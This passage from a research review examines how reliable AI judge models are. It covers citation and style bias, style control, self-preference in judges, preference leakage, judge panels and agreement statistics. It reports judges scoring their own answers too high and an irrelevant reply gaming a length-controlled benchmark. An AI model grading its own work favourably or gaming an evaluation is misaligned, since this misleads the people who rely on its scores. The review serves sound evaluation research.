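The same bias can raise or lower a judge's accuracy, depending on which responses it affects. Suppose a judge picks the better response in 70 of 100 pairs when no response has citations, but is biased against citations. If the response it would have chosen has one, it switches to the other response half the time. If all the weaker responses have citations, 15 of its 30 wrong verdicts become right and its accuracy rises to 85%. If all the better responses have them instead, 35 of its 70 correct verdicts become wrong and its accuracy falls to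 35%.

Lukassen and colleagues found this pattern in every judge except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rewarded citations. The table gives the share of verdicts for the better response.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on weaker response | Citation on better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 75% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 94% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71% | 90% | 35% |
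| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 89% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67% | 88% | 31% |

CALM's own example puts the citation in the weaker response. A test that always put it there would have made the newer judges look much better than they are. The tone test has the same problem. When the weaker response had an emotional tone, the judges from 2026 were right at least 98% of the time, because they had nearly always preferred the stronger response already.

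As with length, a judge's dislike of citations distorts a benchmark's ranking only if some models cite sources more often than others.

### When a penalty is fair

A judge model may be right to mark down a response for an invented citation. GPT-4 Turbo made up the books, web addresses and quotations used in the test, and some are absurd. In an answer about the last step in a young bird's growth, one quotation has Nelson Mandela announcing in 1994 that the bird leaves its nest. A chat model that cites such a source gives the user false information. The label "better" also dates from before the citation was added, so a judge that changes its verdict may be correctly penalizing a response that the citation made worse.

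That defence works only if judges can tell invented sources from real ones. An earlier experiment by Feuer and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they can. A model's score fell by 49% when they added genuine references on the general subject to its responses, and by 48% when they instead added references related to GPT-4's answer to the same question. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the references unnecessary. That complaint may also have been fair, since the genuine references did not always fit the response. Neither study tested real sources that support the answer, the kind users would want a chat model to give.

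### Chatbot Arena's style control

Agreement with human voters, which the makers of judged benchmarks often cite in a judge's defence, is weak evidence against style bias because people react to style as well. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as models. Chatbot Arena therefore introduced style control, which ranks models after allowing for differences in style. Liu and colleagues, who modelled their three styles on it, list the style features as length and Markdown formatting.

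The idea resembles AlpacaEval's length correction. In simplified form, the probability that a voter prefers model A to model B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(b − a − s)),

where a and b are the models' coefficients and s is the estimated effect of the difference in style. Suppose that A and B are equally good but A's formatting gives it an s of 0.4. A then wins about 60% of the votes, and a ranking without the style term would place it about 70 Elo points above B. With the style term, the two models tie.

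Suppose a judge model favors A's formatting exactly as much as the voters do. It also picks A 60% of the time, so its bias helps it agree perfectly with the uncorrected votes. Correcting a judge's scores for style may therefore lower their agreement with raw votes even if it makes them a better measure of content. Comparing the judge with the style-controlled ranking would reveal the bias.

Like the length correction, style control may remove an advantage a model deserved, because it adjusts for useful and decorative headings alike. It also corrects only for the features its designers chose to measure. If a confident tone impresses voters, for example, a correction for length and Markdown leaves most of that effect in place. AlpacaEval's length correction was similarly narrow, and in 2024 an irrelevant reply, repeated for every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

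## Do judge models favour their own answers?

Judge models often choose their own answers over those of other models. Much of this preference disappears once researchers account for how good the answers are and how hard the question is for the judge. Some judges still favour their own answers after both corrections, and a few do so strongly enough to change a ranking.

### When a judge's own answer really is better

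Self-preference is only the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that quality doesn't justify. A judge that picks its own answer in 80 of 100 comparisons isn't biased if that answer was better in all 80, so measuring self-preference requires an independent way to tell which answer was better.

Zheng and colleagues suggested in 2023 that judge models might favour their own answers, and called this bias self-enhancement. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that early tests used only a few judges and opponents, on open-ended tasks with no answer key to show which answer deserved to win. They also describe the best-known explanation, from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), which is based on self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from other text.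 The better a model recognised its own news summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. That correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a model whose summaries are distinctively good could score high on both.

Chen and colleagues used mathematics problems, MMLU and programming tasks, all of which had answer keys. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, judging each pair in both orders. The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the more often it chose its own answers, with correlations of about 0.8. Much of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that exactly one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 97% of the time.

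But when its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own 86% of the time on mathematics and 73% on MMLU. The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge and its opponent answer 100 questions, and only one of them is right on each. The judge is right on 90 and votes for itself on all of those, as well as on 8 of the 10 it gets wrong. Then 92% of its 98 votes for itself are correct, even though it chose its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

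A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, which is also why it gave that answer. It might then accept another model's mistake just as easily. Chen and colleagues' test can't separate this inability from self-preference.

### Unearned credit and missed merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations. They start by splitting a judge's overall bias into two parts. Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is how often the judge votes for its own answer in those cases, and ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is how often it does so when its answer is worse. Its total share of votes for itself is therefore

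Acc × LSP + (1 − Acc) × ILSP.

Subtracting Acc, the share it deserves, gives

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The first term is unearned credit, the votes the judge gives its own answers when they are worse. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it withholds from its own answers when they are better.

If Acc is 0.7, ILSP is 0.5 and LSP is 0.9, then

Bias = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.15 − 0.07 = 0.08.

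The judge votes for its own answer 78% of the time, although that answer is better only 70% of the time. This net bias of 8 points can mislead, because votes for its own worse answers offset votes against its own better ones. If the LSP were 0.79, the bias would be almost zero, but the judge would still choose its own answer in half the cases where it was worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on ILSP.

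As a control, they take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference model's, replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and ask the judge to compare again. If the judge favours the other model's worse answer 45% of the time and its own 50% of the time, only 5 of those 50 percentage points are specific to its own work. The other 45 reflect its difficulty with the question. In the example above, the self-specific part is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5% of all votes, instead of the 15% that looked like unearned credit.

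Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to tests from four earlier studies, with 54 combinations of judge and task. The table gives a selection. The last column is the rate at which the judge voted for its own worse answers minus the rate at which it voted for other models' worse answers, in percentage points.

| Judge | Task | Votes for own worse answer | Self-specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
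| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mathematics | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The last row comes from a repetition of Panickssery and colleagues' summary test. When its own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 still chose it almost half the time, but it chose other models' worse summaries even more often. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. This suggests that neither model's preference for its own text explains much of the original result, though that conclusion relies on GPT-5's labels for which summaries were worse.

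The study's abstract and main text describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. According to the main text, evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving about a tenth. The abstract can be read to mean that the results that stayed statistically significant made up 89.6% of the original preference. The published results support the main text. Across the 50 combinations that don't involve news summaries, ILSP fell by an average of 89.6%. The 28 of 54 combinations that remained significant account for only a little over half of the original total, counting each combination equally.

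Even when read correctly, the figure is an average over very different judges. Some reductions exceeded 100% because the judge favoured other models' bad answers more than its own, and these raise the average. Across the 50 combinations, judges voted for their own worse answers about 39% of the time on average, and about 5 percentage points of that were specific to their own answers. A benchmark judged by Llama 3.3 70B could have a bias several times as large.

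Matching two wrong answers is also imperfect, since one can be much more obviously wrong than the other. Roytburg and colleagues checked this on the questions with answer keys, using only other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B still favoured their own versions by 8 to 13 points, so believing the shared wrong result can't fully explain their preference. The match is weaker for open-ended tasks because other models decided which answers were worse.

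The control also weakens the case for having judges reason step by step before choosing. Chen and colleagues had found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning did not consistently reduce the self-specific part of that tendency. With reasoning, it fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU, but rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics. The −2.8 figure is based on only 28 examples, so the size of that rise is uncertain.

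### Rubrics and newer judges

A rubric should leave less room for self-preference, because the judge has to answer narrow questions and never sees a competing response. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that software can check. They turned the instructions in IFEval and the unit tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, into yes-or-no criteria and asked 12 judges whether each response met them. Their measure is

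share of own failures marked as passes / share of unrelated models' failures marked as passes.

The ratio compares how often a judge wrongly passes its own failed answers with how often it wrongly passes other models' failed answers, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench it was about 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS-120b, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen 3 model. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming given that 97% of its verdicts were correct, because the ratio compares two kinds of rare error. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would also have a ratio of 20. On IFEval most ratios were only slightly above 1.

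Pombal and colleagues checked whether GPT-5's failures were harder to spot. They grouped responses by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest. This rules out the explanation that its failures were harder for judges in general, but they may still have been harder for GPT-5. If GPT-5 misreads a programming task, its code fails, and it may misread the task again as a judge. Other models also fail many tasks that GPT-5 understands, and it may spot those failures more easily. Roytburg and colleagues' method would compare GPT-5's verdicts on its own failures with its verdicts on other models' failures at the same tests, which could settle how much of the ratio is self-preference.

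HealthBench's criteria are partly matters of opinion, so it has no answer key for such a comparison. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. After they adjusted for how generous each judge was overall, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points too high out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points too high. The two Llama models showed no clear self-preference. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals increased the bias more than criteria about accuracy did. In the earlier question about chest pain, a judge's preference for its own response would therefore probably affect its scoring of tone more than its scoring of medical facts.

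Judges also disagree a great deal about models other than themselves. Gemma 3 4B's score for GPT-5 was 12.5 points below the majority's, a larger gap than the bonus it gave its own responses. A judge's high score for itself is therefore weak evidence of self-preference until it is compared with this ordinary disagreement.

Zarei and colleagues made that comparison with their *Guardian* summaries, using GPT-OSS-120b as both a summariser and a judge. With the article placed first and no ties allowed, its summaries won 55.1% of comparisons when it was the judge and 55.3% when the other three models judged. The difference stayed within 1.5 points in all four versions of the test. By contrast, the win rate a judge gave a summariser typically differed from the other judges' by 5 or 6 points, and GPT-4o-mini favoured one Qwen model by 13 to 15 points. Zarei and colleagues found no self-preference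 overall, but they had only one self-judging model and could have missed a small effect. GPT-OSS-120b's ratio of 6 on LiveCodeBench suggests that a judge can show no self-preference on one task and still show it on another.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reaches a different result for medical answers. The researchers compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer got from other judges. Self-preference remained after they allowed for the answer's position and for how generously each judge scored. It also remained for seven of the eight judges when the researchers removed the rubric, so those judges weren't just rewarding answers that fit the criteria.

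Outside judges can also be wrong, because they might all overlook a strength that the model that wrote the answer correctly sees. This limitation also applies to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score responses from 20 models. The study paired responses whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of ten, measured how often each judge chose its own response, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons that didn't involve its responses. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the method 79.8% of the time about whether two responses were equally good.

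More capable judges were not reliably fairer in this test, and some that easily recognised large differences in quality still strongly favoured their own responses. Having judges compare the responses on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. This only requires a longer prompt, but most of the bias remains.

### What happens when the judge is told who wrote an answer

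If self-recognition drives self-preference, removing a model's style from the answers should remove the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having models choose story elements instead of writing. Each of ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, repeatedly picked 20 elements from the same list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

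Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average marks. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusted for each judge's severity and each selector's quality, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points. With those two judges included, it was 0.18 points, but the effect was not significant in a version of the analysis that let the bias vary between judges.

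Next, the researchers told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. The table gives the average marks for selections that each judge had previously rated about equally.

| Actual source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

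The authorship label changed the mark by about 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Most judges raised marks for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another's, but Claude Opus 4.7 only raised them and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. In a second test, on research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall marks by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered marks for feasibility.

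These results show that a belief about authorship can bias a judge, but not that judges form such a belief without being told who wrote an answer. The selections contained none of the wording or formatting that might let a model recognise its own answers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining pattern of choices may have been too faint to recognise, so their blind test can't rule out self-preference in ordinary text.

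Most benchmarks already hide who wrote each response, which avoids the effect of labels but perhaps little else. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that self-preference fell slightly, by about 8%, instead of rising when the models' identities were revealed. The two studies may differ because a model's name carries a reputation, while "your own" does not. But hiding the names did not stop the medical judges from favouring their own answers.

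### Judges related to the tested model

Using a different model as the judge doesn't remove this bias if the judge and the model being tested are from the same family. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as they favoured their own.

A judge can also favour a model trained on text from the judge itself or from a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is named after the resulting rise in scores. Two models are related in this sense if they belong to the same family or if the judge was made by further training the model that generated the text. The tested model, called the student, picks up wording and formatting that the judge scores highly. The effect resembles contamination of an answer key, but the training data carries the judge's preferences instead of the correct answers.

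To measure it, the researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of the same pre-trained model on each set of answers, then had the models that wrote the answers compare two students at a time. For each student, they calculated

(win rate from its related judge − average of both judges' win rates) / average of both judges' win rates,

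and averaged the results for the two students. Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%. Each student averages 50%, so the score is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. If both judges preferred the same student equally, perhaps because it was better, the score would be zero.

| Teachers and judges | Arena-Hard-Auto, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard-Auto, Qwen 2.5 14B | AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 14B |
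|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

If the results were symmetrical, the largest score would mean that a student won about 69% of comparisons when its teacher was the judge and 31% with the other judge. AlpacaEval's length correction evidently didn't remove the effect. But every large score involves Gemini, and the scores for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3 are close to zero. These two judges may prefer similar answers. Each would then also favour the other's student, and the measure wouldn't detect this bias.

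The experiment is an extreme case, because each student was trained only on one teacher's answers. When the researchers mixed in human-written text or answers from many models, the effect shrank as the teacher's share of the training data fell. Developers rarely disclose that share, so a benchmark's makers often can't tell whether a tested model was trained on their judge's answers.

### What other judges and panels solve

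Using a judge from a different model family than the tested model removes the most direct form of self-preference. It costs little and doesn't change how the benchmark works. But it can't guarantee neutrality, because the tested model may have learned from text the judge generated. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites earlier evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, whoever made them. And if a benchmark ranks models from every leading developer, any leading model used as the judge will be related to at least one of them.

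The usual remedy for self-preference is a panel of judges from several model families. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench's questions, then score one another's answers and their own. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each ranked itself first. Qwen 2.5 7B put itself in a tie for first, although the full panel ranked it last. Qwen may have been unable to tell the models apart rather than strongly favouring itself, since it gave all five between 7.87 and 8.02 out of ten.

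A panel of judges doesn't have to cost more than a single judge. Zhu and colleagues rotate the judges across responses, so each response needs only one verdict and each judge marks an equal share. With five verdicts per question, a single randomly chosen judge picked a different top model than the full panel in 51% of trials, compared with 20% under rotation.

The full panel's average still contains some self-preference. If one of five judges gives its own model 5 extra points, that model's average rises by 1 point. When every model has a judge on the panel and all the judges are equally biased, these bonuses don't affect the ranking, but a new model without a judge starts a point behind. On IFEval, a majority vote by Pombal and colleagues' committee of five model families lowered self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

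Excluding each judge when its own model is scored, to make the comparison fairer, can create a new error. In Zhu and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Flash led GPT-5.2 by 8.75 to 8.72 with all five judges included. Without their own judges, Gemini's average falls to 8.47 and GPT-5.2's rises slightly to 8.73. This is mainly because Gemini was a very generous judge, so excluding it removes the panel's highest marks from Gemini's average but not from GPT-5.2's. With only the three judges unrelated to either model, Gemini leads by 8.56 to 8.40. A fair comparison therefore needs the same unrelated judges for both models, or an adjustment for each judge's generosity.

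No rotation or exclusion can remove a bias that the whole panel shares. Suppose each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5. The average of K judges then has an error with a standard deviation of

10 × √(0.5 + 0.5 / K).

With five judges, the error is 7.7 points, and adding more judges never brings it below 7.1. If the judges' errors were independent, five judges would reduce it to 4.5 points.

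Recent studies suggest that judges' errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven collections of graded ratings. In one collection, the labels put 36% of pairs at levels 4 and 5, while none of five judges put more than about 4% there. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot responses, a majority vote of eight judges matched human preferences less well than one small judge trained on such preferences.

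## Can a judge model tell a right answer from a wrong one?

The best judge models of 2026 can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one, as long as they could have answered the question themselves. When they couldn't, giving them a correct reference answer helps a great deal. On work that nobody can quickly check, such as a research proposal, even leading models agree with experts only slightly more often than chance.

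### Preferred answers and correct answers

Researchers test a judge on pairs of responses already labeled with a winner. A preference label marks the response that a person liked better, and a correctness label marks the one that agrees with an answer key. In the earlier example about the list from 25 to 100, a hurried rater might prefer the friendly, well-formatted reply that gives 75, so the preference label would go to that reply even though the correct answer is 76. A judge equally swayed by formatting would match the preference label but not the correctness label.

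*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and Montgomery, 2024) uses correctness labels instead of preference labels like those in MT-Bench. Its questions come from difficult datasets that already had answer keys. A model answers each question several times, and software checks its answers against the key. If the model gets a question right at least once and wrong at least once, one answer of each kind makes a pair for the judge to compare. Both answers come from the same model, so they tend to look alike, and the judge can't rely much on polish or length.

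The main set has 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. In 2024, many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Reward models scored between 59% and 64%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of AI benchmarks.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. It can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of the responses in a test are correct, a judge that marks everything as correct agrees with 90% of the labels. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

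κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the chance agreement, which is the judge's share of each verdict multiplied by that verdict's share of the labels, summed over all verdicts. For the judge that marks everything as correct, p_e is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For a judge that chooses between two responses, each of which wins half the time, p_e is 0.5, so raw agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6.

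Kappa also depends on how the test is set up. RewardBench pairs preferred responses with rejected ones. Its official script for testing chat models as judges randomises the order of each pair, but the standard loading software always puts the preferred response first. Every label is then "A", and p_o and p_e both equal the share of verdicts for A, so even a perfect judge would get no credit. Norman and colleagues had expected kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark. After they randomised the order, their 21 judges scored between 0.62 and 0.90.

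### How well 21 judges did

The same judges scored between 0.38 and 0.51 on MT-Bench and between 0.27 and 0.88 on JudgeBench. The table gives a selection, with each judge's rank among the 21 in brackets.

| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench | Kappa on JudgeBench | Raw agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 96.4% |
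| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 (7) | 0.606 (9) | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 79.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.451 (9) | 0.487 (14) | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 66.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.392 (20) | 0.271 (21) | 65.6% |

A developer who chose a judge by its MT-Bench result would prefer Llama 3.3 70B to MiniMax M2.7, although Llama picks the wrong answer on JudgeBench about 2.5 times as often. MT-Bench also shows almost none of the progress from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The three models' kappas differ by less than 0.01 on MT-Bench, but rise from 0.31 to 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench.

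Part of the reason is that preference labels are noisy. Suppose that a judge picks the truly better response with probability a, and that each label is right with probability r. If the two make their mistakes independently and each position wins half the time,

κ = (2a − 1)(2r − 1).

With perfect labels, a judge that is right 95% of the time gets a kappa of 0.90 and one that is right 75% of the time gets 0.50. If one label in five is wrong, they get 0.54 and 0.30, so the gap shrinks to 60% of its former size. But the spread of kappas on MT-Bench is only 22% of the spread on JudgeBench, so that much label noise can't be the whole explanation. The rest probably comes from what the judges have to do. In many MT-Bench pairs, even a weak judge can see the difference, such as when one reply is fuller or clearer, whereas a JudgeBench pair usually requires the judge to find a mistake.

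Newer judges also score higher on JudgeBench than on Arena-Expert, a set of preference labels. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports results for seven recent models, which scored from 71.4% to 93.5% on JudgeBench but only from 59.0% to 66.4% on Arena-Expert. Kimi K3 scored highest of the seven on JudgeBench and lowest on Arena-Expert. The voters may have preferred some wrong answers, so the low score doesn't show that Kimi K3 is a poor judge of expert conversations.

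The order of the responses shouldn't affect a judge that knows which answer is right, but a judge that can't find the mistake may rely on order or something else irrelevant. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order, Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 changed fewer on JudgeBench (2.2%) than on MT-Bench (3.8%).

These JudgeBench scores may be too low for some models and too high for others. Norman and colleagues limited built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, which is a serious handicap on a test that often requires working through a problem. On the other hand, JudgeBench has been public since 2024 and draws on older datasets, so newer judges may have been trained on some of the questions.

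### Is "kappa deflation" real?

Norman and colleagues call the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it was between 34 and 41 percentage points for every judge. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell responses apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

If both figures describe the same comparisons, the formula gives the chance agreement:

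p_e = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69.

Raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 imply chance agreement of about 0.69. That is far too high, because Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced between A, B and tie, and put chance agreement at about one third. With that value, kappa would be 0.77.

The likely explanation is that the two figures cover different comparisons. Norman and colleagues leave out every pair that people called a tie when they calculate raw agreement, but they don't mention leaving those pairs out of kappa. Suppose that kappa includes them and that a third of the labels are ties. A kappa of 0.511 then requires agreement of

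0.511 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 0.674

across all the pairs. Gemini's matches on the pairs with a clear winner contribute 0.849 × 2/3 = 0.566. The remaining 0.108 has to come from the ties, which means that Gemini recognised about a third of them. That is quite plausible for a judge that usually names a winner.

On these assumptions, Gemini's 34-point gap has two roughly equal parts. Putting ties back in lowers agreement from 84.9% to 67.4%, and correcting for chance lowers the figure by another 16 points. Kappa is meant to measure only the second part. The first reflects a real weakness, since the judge often names a winner where people saw none, but it is unrelated to lucky guesses.

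JudgeBench has a smaller discrepancy that tied labels can't explain, because one answer in every pair is correct. If the correct answer comes first about half the time, Gemini's raw agreement of 96.4% should give a kappa of about 0.93, but the published figure is 0.841. An uneven split of the labels is unlikely to explain the gap, because it would raise chance agreement almost equally for Claude Opus 4.6, which matched nearly as many labels but has a higher kappa. Perhaps the kappa calculation counts a judge's own ties and unreadable verdicts as errors while the raw figure ignores them. If so, the difference would arise if only about 5% of Gemini's verdicts were ties or unreadable.

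Norman and colleagues are right that 85% agreement on MT-Bench is less impressive than it sounds, and their advice to report kappa is sound. But how far kappa falls below raw agreement depends mostly on how a benchmark sets up its labels and ties, so the drop shouldn't be used to measure how much a judge is guessing. Ideally, a study would calculate both agreement and kappa on the same pairs and report how often the judge and the human raters called a tie.

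### When the judge can't answer the question

JudgeBench scores have a simple, if rough, interpretation. Suppose that a judge always chooses correctly when it can solve the problem and guesses when it can't. If it can solve a share s of the problems, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) / 2.

By this formula, GPT-4o, at 66.7%, could settle only a third of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 95.6%, could settle 91%. Real judges don't fit the formula exactly, because they can sometimes spot an error in a solution they couldn't have written, and a persuasive wrong answer can mislead them about a problem they could have solved.

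*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared how well judge models answer questions with how well they grade answers to the same questions, using 1,200 responses that people had labelled as correct or incorrect. The two abilities were closely linked. Even judges that agreed well with people overall graded poorly on questions they couldn't answer.

A judge's overall accuracy can hide poor grading on the questions it can't answer itself. Suppose a judge can answer 90% of a benchmark's questions and grades 95% of the responses to those questions correctly, but only 60% of the responses to the rest. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%. But if the tested models are stronger than the judge, they may differ mainly on the hardest tenth of the questions, where the judge's grades are little better than guesses.

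Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a correct answer written by a person. The judge then compares two answers instead of solving the problem, which is close to what a matcher does. In their tests, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, agreed with people more often when given high-quality references than GPT-4o did when given references written by a model. So for questions with a definite answer, benchmark makers may gain more by paying an expert to write the references than by paying for a stronger judge.

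A reference that the judge writes itself is less useful, because it is most likely to be wrong on the questions where the judge needs help. But writing a solution first can still keep the judge from being misled by the responses. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had its own solutions to refer to. Without them, the responses had misled it about at least one problem that it could solve.

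A wrong reference can be worse than none. Suppose that a judge is right 80% of the time without references, and that with one it reaches the verdict the reference supports 97% of the time. In the worst case, every wrong reference supports the wrong verdict. If a share q of the references are correct, the judge's accuracy is

0.97q + 0.03(1 − q).

This is above 80% only if q is more than about 0.82. For a judge that is already right 95% of the time, q has to be about 0.98. Strong judges therefore gain little from unchecked references and may lose accuracy on very hard questions, where answer keys contain the most errors.

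### Judging work that nobody can quickly check

Some judgments have no reference answer. An experienced researcher may have a firm view of which of two research proposals is better, but finding out whether she is right could take months of work. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict such views, using proposals for experiments meant to make AI systems safer.

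Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field took part. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when two researchers compared the same two proposals for a question, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the text. After the discussions, researchers who reported strong confidence agreed with researchers from the other pair 68% of the time.

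Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one proposal would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, 18 with proposals for the same question and 74 with proposals for different questions. They estimated that another expert would agree with the labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

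Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of the models, at 60%. The lowest score was about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the strongest models at other tasks. If each proposal in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54 and 60% to a kappa of 0.20.

The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. Fable 5 scored narrowly above chance, and no other model's score clearly differed from guessing. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is less likely to be due to chance.

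Some of the errors were systematic. The rubric told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. The models' explanations suggest that this still decided 42% of their verdicts when the two proposals addressed the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points.

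Fable 5's results fit this account. Its choices matched the experts' on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. If that figure and its overall score of 60% come from the same runs, it matched them on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs. Random guessing would have matched about 9, so Fable 5 seems to have consistently favored something the researchers had decided to ignore. More reasoning raised its overall score from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest setting, but no other model improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

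Swapping the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to score lower, even though Baig and colleagues averaged over the two orders.

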